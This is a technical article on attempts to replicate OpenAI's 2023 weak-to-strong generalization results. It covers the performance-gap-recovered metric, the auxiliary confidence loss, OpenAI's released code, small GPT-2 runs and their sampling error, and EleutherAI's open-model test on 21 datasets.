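# Replications and robustness of weak-to-strong generalization results

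## The original experiment and the claims to be replicated

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large language model that learns a task from a smaller model's answers, mistakes included, often becomes more accurate than the smaller model. OpenAI's Superalignment team reported this in December 2023. The company had formed the team earlier that year to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account, and its peer-reviewed conference version (2024) has the same headline numbers.

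Developers steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated behavior more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one, which they may not be able to do for, say, a million lines of intricate code from a model that programs better than they do. The OpenAI team had no such model, so to study this problem it used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

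The large model was trained on the small model's answers, so if it fitted them perfectly, it would reproduce every error and score just as badly. The researchers hoped that the large model had already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text), so that even flawed labels would be enough to show it which task to do.

### Three training runs

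Each result depends on three rounds of finetuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. For the language tasks, the rounds are as follows.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The researchers split a dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or premise on the same side. They finetune a small model on the correct labels of the first half, then have it predict labels for the second half.
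2. **The strong student.** They finetune a larger model on those predictions. It gets no correct labels at any point. If the training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss (the standard penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the label) with nothing added, this is naive finetuning.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score stands for what the model can do on the task with perfect supervision.

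All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest, GPT-4 itself, used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in Burns and colleagues' paper is a small relative of GPT-4 with roughly GPT-2's ability.

The team ran this procedure in three settings. The largest was a set of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, inference, sentiment and other subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several items, each asking whether one candidate answer was correct. The team balanced the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%. In this setting the student was trained on soft labels, which are the supervisor's probabilities (such as 70% yes, 30% no), rather than hard labels, which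 give only its preferred answer.

In the chess setting, models had to produce the best first move in puzzles from lichess.org. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, each with the single move it rated most likely. The third setting was reward modeling, the step in human-feedback training where a model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It used comparison data from the training of ChatGPT's reward models, again with soft labels.

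The settings differ in training procedure as well as subject matter. Training ran for two passes over the data on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modeling. Only the language runs used early stopping, which ends training when a score on held-out data peaks (here, agreement with the weak labels). A difference between the language and chess results could therefore come from the task, the training procedure or both.

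### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, Burns and colleagues defined a measure they call performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has made up 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

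A side experiment on images shows that PGR cannot rank students by quality. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were simple classifiers on top of two stronger vision models, which had learned from images without labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. The second student is 3.5 points more accurate but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close. If they are at 60% and 62%, a single point of student accuracy moves PGR by 50 points.

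### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning pushes the student toward the supervisor's wrong answers just as hard as toward its right ones. The team's main remedy on language tasks was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the weak label:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

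Here CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's predicted probability of "yes" on input x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's soft label. The last symbol is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts.

The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so it counts as 1. Naive finetuning would lower the student's probability toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which slightly reinforces the student's answer. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement, describes this as letting the strong model confidently disagree with its supervisor where necessary.

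Three settings matter to anyone who wants to reproduce the method.

- α starts at zero and climbs to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so at the outset the weak labels do all the steering.
- The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. At 0.5 the target in the example would be 0.65, which still pulls the student back toward its supervisor.
- The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced, and it is practical only for tasks with few classes. For most datasets and model pairs the balancing made little difference, but in a few settings it helped a lot.

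### The claims

The results come down to four claims that other researchers can test.

1. **Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere.** With naive finetuning, PGR was positive in virtually every setting and for almost every pairing of sizes.
2. **On language tasks, PGR rises with student size.** It also rises with supervisor size. The median across tasks stayed above 20% even for very weak supervisors paired with far larger students, and for the largest students it was often above 50%.
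3. **The confidence loss greatly enlarges the gain when the gap between models is wide.** With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it lifted median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning.
4. **Chess and reward modeling behave differently.** On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could pass 40% when the two models were close in size, and fell as the student grew. In reward modeling naive finetuning usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Bootstrapping, in which the small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for the next, helped on chess with two intermediate models in the chain. In preliminary runs it gave small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modeling.

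The first claim is about whether the basic effect exists. The third claim and the bootstrapping part of the fourth are about whether particular methods make it larger. Burns and colleagues were much more guarded about the methods: "None of our methods work consistently in all settings." OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the confidence method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. There, the team got better results by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training.

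The team also tried several methods that failed to improve on naive finetuning: stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank finetuning (which restricts how far training can change the model), a loss designed for noisy labels, averaging the model's weights over training, and training for consistent answers to rephrased inputs. Keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. The team did not tune these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence against them, but the failures do suggest that beating the naive baseline was hard from the start.

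The size of the improvement in the third claim is less certain than it looks, because Burns and colleagues give different baselines for it. In their introduction, they report that naive finetuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovers "about half" of the gap, and that adding the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80%. In their results section, they give a baseline of about 25% for the smallest supervisor, and in an appendix, around 0.2. It is unclear whether the GPT-2-level supervisor and the smallest supervisor are the same model. The loss adds about 30 or about 55 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Both figures are medians across datasets, and on some datasets the loss did little or made results worse.

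The first claim also has a condition, which comes from the team's own experiments. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though both were trained on the supervisors' answers. That suggests the effect depends on errors that are hard for the student to predict. To check, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. Average PGR dropped to 0.002 with naive finetuning and to 0.046 with the confidence loss. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched a weak model's, the student could far outperform the labels. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not fully determine how much its student will gain, and a replication that uses a different supervisor may change the kind of errors as well as their number.

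### What protected the results from overfitting

Researchers who try many methods against the same tests risk keeping the one that happens to suit those tests. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process, and they tuned training settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. (Eight of 22 leaves 14 untouched by tuning, which may be why an appendix speaks of "most" of the datasets as held out.)

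The team had not tuned anything on GPT-4, which is a fairly good safeguard for the third claim in particular, because the jump to nearly 80% came with GPT-4 as the student. The safeguard is incomplete because the median covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat it exactly

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original experiment exactly, mainly because the models are unavailable. OpenAI never released the smaller models in the GPT-4 family, and the published plots give their sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI has since ended access to GPT-4 itself. Its *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and customers' finetuned versions of it. OpenAI has also closed its finetuning service to new customers, and in January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs.

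The reward-modeling data is proprietary, so outsiders can only approximate this setting, the least encouraging of the three, with other preference data. The 22 language datasets are public, and Burns and colleagues list them, but they replaced the names with randomly ordered numbers in the plots of individual datasets, citing confidentiality. A researcher can train open models on BoolQ, one of the 22, but cannot look up GPT-4's score on it, so only the medians and general trends can be compared. OpenAI published code alongside the paper, but in the notes to that code, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues call it a re-implementation and warn that its settings are not exactly those of the paper.

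The follow-up work therefore falls somewhere between two kinds of study. A direct replication repeats the original experiment as closely as possible, with the same datasets, the same three runs and the same losses, but uses open models in place of the GPT-4 family and perhaps new random seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the data). A re-test applies a published method in a new setup, often as a baseline for a newer method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is an example of a re-test. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both this study and the 2023 paper, but the new study used open Qwen models and newly built datasets, and ran earlier methods mainly for comparison.

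If a close replication does not find the effect, that is direct evidence against the original claim. A re-test that does not find it is harder to interpret, because the new data, the new models or light tuning of the baseline could be the cause. But a successful re-test is stronger evidence than another success in the original setup, because it shows that the result does not depend on that setup.

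Model size complicates this further for the confidence loss. According to the third claim, the method gives a large gain only when the gap between supervisor and student is very wide, and gives slightly worse results for smaller students. A small open model that gains nothing from the method is therefore consistent with the original results. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, saw this with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Assuming GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, it estimated that its pair falls in a part of the original plot where the loss makes little difference.

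## OpenAI's released code and small GPT-2 runs

The code OpenAI published with the paper runs the whole experiment on models that anyone can download, so it is the natural place to start a replication. In the notes to the code, Ecoffet and colleagues warn that it is not well tested and uses different settings from the paper. In their experience, it still gives "qualitatively similar results when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds."

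The word "qualitatively" in that warning means that nobody should expect to match the paper's PGR figures. The two conditions mean that someone who runs the code once, on two models of similar size, may see no effect at all. The paper claims, without such conditions, that students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. Both conditions have a good statistical reason, though a sceptic could complain that the warning excuses failures in advance. A small GPT-2 run shows that reason clearly.

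### What the code covers

The main program handles yes-or-no classification on five datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), BoolQ (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension), Amazon product reviews and Anthropic's data on which chatbot replies people preferred. The paper used 22 datasets and also tested chess, which the program leaves out. The preference data is closest to the paper's reward-modeling setting, but here the model receives one reply at a time and predicts whether it was the preferred one.

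The code comes with settings for four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Qwen (1.8 to 72 billion parameters). The GPT-2 models are the ones OpenAI released openly in 2019, not the "GPT-2-level" model related to GPT-4 that the paper used. A comment in the code describes the learning rates as "not particularly tuned." EleutherAI later based part of its library on this code.

Users can choose among three losses. The default is ordinary cross-entropy, which gives naive finetuning. The others are the auxiliary confidence loss and a "product" loss, whose target multiplies the weak label by the student's prediction and rescales the result.

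A reader of the code can find several of the differences that the warning mentions:

- The paper's language runs used early stopping. The code trains for two full passes over the data and evaluates the final model.
- The maximum weight α in the confidence loss is 0.5 for every model, while the paper used 0.75 for its largest students.
- In the paper, α climbs to its maximum over the first 20% of training. In the code it creeps from 0 to 0.05 over the first 10% and then jumps straight to 0.5.
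- The paper set the confidence threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". The code matches the share of "yes" to the average weak label in the batch.

So anyone who takes the confidence loss from this code as a baseline is not testing the version that took GPT-4 to nearly 80%.

The main script also saves computation by training each model only once on correct labels and using that run as both a supervisor and a ceiling. These runs use the first half of the training data and the students train on the second half, so a student and its ceiling learn from different questions as well as different labels. An older script, still in the repository, trains the student and the ceiling on the same half.

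The repository has a separate program for the image experiment, and its notes give results that can be compared with the paper's. With AlexNet (56.6%) as the supervisor, one student reached 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the other reached 66.6% against 74.0%. The PGRs are about 0.67 and 0.57, compared with 0.58 and 0.42 in the paper. The second student's accuracy was 2.4 points higher than in the paper. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is about half a point, so the gap is more likely due to different settings than to luck. The effect appears in both versions, and the two students keep the same order, which is a fair illustration of "qualitatively similar".

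### What a seed changes

The seed option in this code changes which questions go into the supervisor's half of the data and the order in which the models train on them. It does not affect the initial weights, because the pretrained weights are fixed and the new classification layer starts at zero. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) is off by default, so it adds no randomness either.

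On SciQ, the seed also changes the test set. The code turns each multiple-choice question into a yes-or-no item by showing either the correct answer or one of three wrong ones, and the seed determines which answer is shown. Runs with different seeds therefore use the same test questions, but many of the answers to be judged are different. BoolQ requires no such choice, so its test set is the same for every seed.

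### A run with two GPT-2 models

The example command in the notes trains the smallest GPT-2 and the next size up, GPT-2-medium. It uses SciQ, naive finetuning and a single seed unless told otherwise. One user ran it on a rented graphics card, after changing a line that no longer worked with newer software libraries, and got these accuracies:

| Model | Labels it trained on | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
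| GPT-2 | correct | 0.650 |
| GPT-2-medium | correct | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 | from GPT-2 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2-medium | from GPT-2 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2-medium | from GPT-2-medium | 0.689 |

The student, GPT-2-medium trained by GPT-2, beat its supervisor by 0.005, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.049. That gives

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.655 - 0.650}{0.699 - 0.650} \approx 0.10$$

A control in the same run makes this small positive result less convincing. A second copy of GPT-2 learned from the first one's labels and scored 0.002 higher than its supervisor, even though it had no extra ability. The larger student beat this copy by 0.003. That is three questions if the test had 1,000, which would fit accuracies in steps of 0.001.

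The last row gives an idea of how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to model size. GPT-2-medium lost one point when it learned from another GPT-2-medium, which is twice the size of the gain used to calculate the PGR of 0.10.

PGR is also very sensitive to the supervisor's score here. It would have been about 0.25, a respectable gain, if GPT-2 had scored one point lower (0.640), and about −0.13, a loss, if GPT-2 had scored one point higher (0.660).

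### The sampling error of PGR

The 0.10 is uncertain partly because each model's accuracy is measured on a finite sample of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. For right-or-wrong scoring, an accuracy p measured on n questions then has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With 1,000 questions and accuracies between 0.65 and 0.70, that is about 0.015 for each of the three models.

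To carry these errors over to PGR, write S for the student's accuracy, W for the supervisor's and C for the ceiling's, so that PGR = (S − W)/(C − W). A small change in each score moves PGR at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial S} = \frac{1}{C-W}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial C} = \frac{-\text{PGR}}{C-W}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial W} = \frac{-(1-\text{PGR})}{C-W}$$

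If the three errors are independent, the variance of PGR is approximately the sum of each squared rate times the squared standard error (s.e.) of that score:

$$\text{Var}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\text{s.e.}(S)^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\text{s.e.}(C)^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\text{s.e.}(W)^2}{(C-W)^2}$$

When PGR is near 0, its standard error depends almost entirely on the student's and supervisor's errors. As PGR approaches 1, the ceiling's error matters more and the supervisor's drops out. For the GPT-2 run, the square root of the numerator is about 0.020, and dividing it by the gap of 0.049 gives a standard error of about 0.41. A 95% interval around the PGR of 0.10 would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.9, so the run is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

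This is too pessimistic, because all three models answered the same questions. If the sample contains many easy ones, all three scores rise together and much of the error cancels. For a difference between two models, Miller subtracts from the variance twice the product of their standard errors and the correlation between their question-by-question scores. The same reasoning extends to PGR. The student's score has weight 1 and the other two have weights that sum to −1, so if all three pairs of models have the same correlation ρ and similar standard errors, the variance is multiplied by about 1 − ρ.

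At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the GPT-2 run falls from 0.41 to about 0.29. At 0.8 it is about 0.19, still nearly twice the PGR. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of one model's accuracy, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.5. A student that learned from its supervisor's labels may well agree with it more than two unrelated models do, which would make the correlation higher.

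The student's five-question gain would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if the two models' results were correlated in the most favorable way. In that case, the student got five questions right that its supervisor got wrong, and the two had identical results on all the others. If each of those five questions was equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same one about 6% of the time.

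### Why small gaps make PGR explode

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated by dividing by the accuracy gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling, so halving that gap doubles the standard error. With GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, and a correlation of 0.5, a replicator would need around 34,000 test questions to bring the standard error of PGR down to 0.05, but far fewer with a pair of models that had a wider gap.

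The formula is only an approximation, and it works badly when the gap is small compared with the error in the gap. The measured gap can then be close to zero, where PGR can take almost any value, or below zero, where PGR changes sign. To deal with this, Ecoffet and colleagues drop pairs in which the ceiling does not beat the supervisor and take the median PGR of the rest in the repository's plotting notebook. The median limits the effect of extreme values, but a pair with a gap of one question still passes the filter, and one more correct answer by the student raises its PGR by 1.0. PGRs above 1, such as the one *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports for GPT-2-medium supervising GPT-2-large on SciQ, also need caution.

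The number of test questions matters just as much, and the older script uses few. The default is 200, and the example command in the script's notes sets 100, with GPT-2-medium supervising GPT-2-large. At around 65 to 70% accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of almost five points for each model, which is as large as the gap in the GPT-2 run above.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used math problems instead of yes-or-no questions, and scored the same trained models on a 500-problem test and a 5,000-problem test. One student's PGR fell from 1.00 on the small test to 0.76 on the large one. Of 13 students, seven had a PGR above 1 on the small test and three did on the large one. The paper attributes the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower score on the larger test (9.3% against 11.4%). That doesn't explain the drop for most of the students, because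 a lower supervisor score raises PGR when PGR is below 1. The drop came mainly from lower student scores and a slightly higher ceiling. The 13 students also share one supervisor and one ceiling, so an error in either shifts all of their PGRs.

### Seed noise and test-item noise

More seeds do not solve the problem of too few test questions. Seed noise is the variation in scores when somebody trains the models again. Test-item noise is the variation that would come from a different, equally good set of questions. Wang points out that repeated training with new seeds cannot reveal the second kind, because the questions stay the same every time. If K runs share one test set, the variance of their average is roughly

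$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) \approx V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{seeds}}}{K}$$

and more runs shrink only the last term. The opposite mistake is just as easy. The evaluation code prints a standard error next to each accuracy, but it computes this from the test answers of a single trained model, so it cannot show whether the next training run would come out two points lower. On SciQ, this code mixes the two kinds a little, since a new seed also changes which answers appear in the test. On BoolQ it keeps them apart.

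In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), test-item error appears to be much larger than variation between runs. With OPT-1.3B (a small open model from Meta) supervising Qwen-7B on CosmosQA, the student scored 0.687 ± 0.005 on 1,000 test questions, and PGR was 0.218 ± 0.022. Test-item error at this accuracy would be about 0.015, so the ± 0.005 presumably describes variation between runs. The PGR and the ceiling of 0.847 imply a supervisor accuracy of about 0.64 and a gap of about 0.2. The test-item error for PGR is then about 0.09 if the errors are independent, or 0.07 if their correlation is 0.5. Both are at least three times the reported ± 0.022, so the PGR is much less precise than it looks, though still clearly positive.

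### Wider gaps with the same code

Other researchers have run OpenAI's setup on the pairs that its notes recommend. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) built on the code and kept its default training settings, with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors and Qwen-14B as the student. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* also matched the repository's settings for a test on SciQ. The table shows the results of naive finetuning on SciQ, and its last two columns give the formula's results for 1,000 test questions.

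| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | s.e., independent errors | s.e., correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2-medium | 65.0% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 83.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

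The bottom row is the best evidence here that the released code reproduces the basic effect. GPT-2 is about as accurate as in the top row, but its student gains 13 points instead of half a point. No plausible test-item error would remove a gain that large. The two Qwen-1.8B rows also show real gains, but their size is less certain.

Two groups ran the pair in the third row, which gives a rough check on reproducibility. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports the same supervisor score, a ceiling of 93.5% and a student at 88.6%, for a PGR of 0.49. The two groups' students differ by half a point, and their PGRs by about 0.05. The entire effect in the GPT-2 run was half a point of student accuracy. The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but if both left the seed at its default of 0, they used the same data split and the same test answers, so it is little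 evidence of what other seeds would give.

A wide gap makes PGR more precise, but it does not guarantee a large gain. On BoolQ, Lang and colleagues found that Qwen-14B reached only 65.9% when supervised by GPT-2, which scored 64.9% itself. The ceiling was 89.9%, so the PGR was 0.04. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, it was 0.18. On CosmosQA, both supervisors gave a PGR of about 0.21. All six of their naive PGRs are positive, as expected from the paper, but they range from almost nothing to nearly half of the gap. The runs meet the size condition in OpenAI's warning, but Lang and colleagues report one figure for each combination with no spread across seeds, so it is unclear whether the runs also meet the condition about multiple seeds.

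## EleutherAI's test on 21 datasets

EleutherAI came much closer than the runs above to repeating the whole language experiment with open models, because it used all 22 original datasets. Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose published the study in 2024 as a blog post, *Experiments in weak-to-strong generalization*. They found the basic effect on every dataset that left room for it, but none of the roughly ten methods they tried for enlarging the effect worked consistently.

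### Design

The weak supervisor is Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the strong student is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The two models have different developers and training data, whereas the supervisor and student in the original experiment both came from the GPT-4 family. This could affect the result, since Burns and colleagues found that a student gains more when its supervisor's errors are hard for the student to predict.

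EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts:

- a part with correct labels, which trains the supervisor
- a part with the supervisor's predictions, which trains the student
- a validation part, also with the supervisor's predictions, which determines when the student's training stops
- a test part with correct labels, which gives the score of every model.

The decision to stop training the student therefore does not depend on correct labels. Early stopping also makes the design closer to the original paper's than OpenAI's released code is.

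| | Burns and colleagues, language tasks | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 family | Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B |
| Finetuning | all weights | low-rank (rank 8) |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 3 |
| Score | accuracy | ROC AUC |
| Early stopping | agreement with weak labels | ROC AUC on weak labels |
| Student's default loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy plus confidence loss, α = 0.5 |
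| Datasets | 22 | 25, of which 4 dropped |

Low-rank finetuning takes far less memory than retraining all the weights. The learning rates were 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student. Mallen and Belrose (2024) used the same rates and the same two models in a follow-up, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They had tuned the rates with correct labels on two of the datasets, Amazon Polarity and BoolQ. If the rates in the first study came from the same tuning, correct labels slightly and indirectly influenced the students in that study too.

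The choice of metric matters more. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose a model gives three "yes" items scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three "no" items 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. The "yes" item has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, the accuracy is five out of six. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.89, but all six scores would fall below the cutoff and accuracy would drop to three out of six.

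A PGR calculated from AUC is not comparable with the accuracy-based PGRs in the previous sections, because a student can rank answers better than its supervisor without getting more of them right. AUC also doesn't measure any benefit that comes only from moving the cutoff. This matters particularly for the confidence loss, because its original version includes balancing.

The 25 datasets are the original 22, a second version of SciQ, and two additions. The two versions of SciQ differ in whether each question comes with a supporting passage. The additions are evidently Anthropic's data on preferred chatbot replies and Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews, because a later paper lists both as datasets from this study and neither is among the original 22.

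EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUC above 0.999. Three come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and the fourth is OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that require some reasoning. Near-perfect scores on these datasets are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and may mean that the conversion to yes-or-no items left some clue to the answers in the data. Excluding the four was right in any case, because with a gap of less than 0.001 between supervisor and ceiling, PGR would be mostly noise.

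### The student beat its supervisor on all 21

PGR was above zero on all 21 remaining datasets. If the student had been equally likely to score above or below its supervisor on each dataset, the chance of scoring above it on all 21 would be about one in two million. The datasets are not fully independent, so that figure overstates the evidence, but luck is still not a plausible explanation. EleutherAI charts the gain on each dataset but reports no average or median, so the evidence is firmer on the direction of the effect than on its size.

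EleutherAI trains its students with the confidence loss at α = 0.5 unless it specifies otherwise. Its headline result therefore probably applies to students with some protection against their supervisor's errors, whereas the original claim was that naive finetuning is enough.

EleutherAI also trained students on the same datasets with plain cross-entropy (naive finetuning). These students did at least as well as the confidence-loss students on five of the 21 datasets. The confidence-loss students beat their supervisors on those five, so the naive students must have too. The naive students did worse on the other 16, and EleutherAI does not state whether they still beat their supervisors on all of them. They probably did on most, since the two losses generally gave similar results and EleutherAI concludes that the "basic form" of the effect appears consistently. The study therefore clearly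 replicates the effect with the confidence loss, and probably with naive finetuning.

Unlike the small GPT-2 run, EleutherAI's test does not report a control in which a second copy of the small model learns from the first copy's labels. Some of the gain on each dataset could therefore come from retraining on a model's soft labels, which can help even when the student is no more capable than its supervisor.

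### A common idea behind the added methods

Burns and colleagues attribute the effect to salience, meaning that pretraining has already made the task clear to the student. EleutherAI puts the explanation in Bayesian terms. The weak labels fit the supervisor's habits, including its mistakes, better than they fit the truth, so the data favors imitation. But the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth, because pretraining has made it the more natural pattern to learn. The result depends on whether this prior outweighs the evidence from the labels.

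If that is right, anything that makes the student rely more on its prior and less on the labels should increase the gain. All the methods below are attempts to do this. Regularization does the same in ordinary statistics, where a penalty on complicated solutions acts like a prior in favor of simple ones.

### Training the student on its own labels

In strong-to-strong training, the trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B learns from the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on those examples, the new labels contain fewer errors. The method should also limit overfitting, since a new copy that imitated the first student perfectly would do no worse. EleutherAI ran two rounds and found no consistent improvement.

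The method uses two models of the same size, unlike the bootstrapping in the original paper. One possible reason it failed is that the errors left after the first round are the student's own. A copy with the same pretraining may learn them easily, and easily learned errors prevent a student from improving on its labels. Running many rounds is also risky because the student would be expected to drift toward whatever pattern is most salient to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

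### Two other loss functions

The entropy loss is a variant of the confidence loss that skips the rounding. Part of the student's training target is then its own probability, such as 0.8, instead of 1. This is equivalent to adding a penalty on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot H\big(f(x)\big)$$

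The two losses sound almost identical, but they act on different examples. Write p for the student's probability of "yes" and z for its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). For a prediction that counts as "yes", the rounded version pushes z upward with a strength of α(1−p), and the entropy version with a strength of α·z·p(1−p). Leaving out the common factor α gives these values:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Push from the confidence loss | Push from the entropy loss |
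|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The confidence loss acts most strongly on undecided predictions, while the entropy loss barely moves them and mainly strengthens predictions that already lean one way. The entropy loss also doesn't balance "yes" and "no" predictions. In EleutherAI's version of the confidence loss, the threshold for rounding is the median of the student's last 32 predictions. The original takes the threshold from the current batch, but EleutherAI's program processed one example at a time and combined the results of 32 before each update. If the median is 0.7, a prediction of 0.6 counts as "no" and the confidence loss pushes it down, whereas the entropy loss would push it up.

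The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy that skips every example on which the student is confident. EleutherAI set the limit at the median confidence of the weak labels. If the weak labels' median distance from 0.5 is 0.3, the student trains only on examples where its own probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The weak labels then cannot overturn the student's confident answers, even when those answers are wrong.

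Neither the entropy loss nor the confidence-window loss was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. EleutherAI concluded that the confidence loss wasn't convincingly better either, though there were some signs of a benefit (see the statistics below).

### Probes on the student's activations

Another group of methods uses probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. EleutherAI trained them on activations from the middle of the pretrained Llama model (layer 16 of 32), with the weak supervisor's predictions as labels. The nearest-neighbor probe classifies a question using the weak labels of the 50 questions with the most similar activations. The logistic-regression probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. More neighbors or a heavier penalty makes the probe depend less on individual weak labels and more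 on broad patterns in the activations.

EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- **Prediction.** The probe answers the test questions itself, with no finetuned student.
- **Relabeling.** The probe gives new labels to the training data, and the student learns from those instead of the supervisor's.
- **Filtering.** The student trains on the supervisor's labels, minus the 10% that the probe disagrees with most.

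All three performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The probes did badly on many datasets, in some cases with PGRs below the chart's range, though they outperformed the student on a few. Changing the settings did not help much. With more than 50 neighbors, the nearest-neighbor probe got steadily worse on most datasets and slowly improved on some. On the datasets where logistic regression worked at all, it did best at about the penalty EleutherAI had chosen. Middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones.

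These failures are stronger evidence against the probes than against relying on the student's prior. Finetuning can adjust every layer of the student to the task, but a probe can use only the information in one layer of the unmodified model. If the probe is less accurate than the supervisor, relabeling adds errors and filtering discards good examples.

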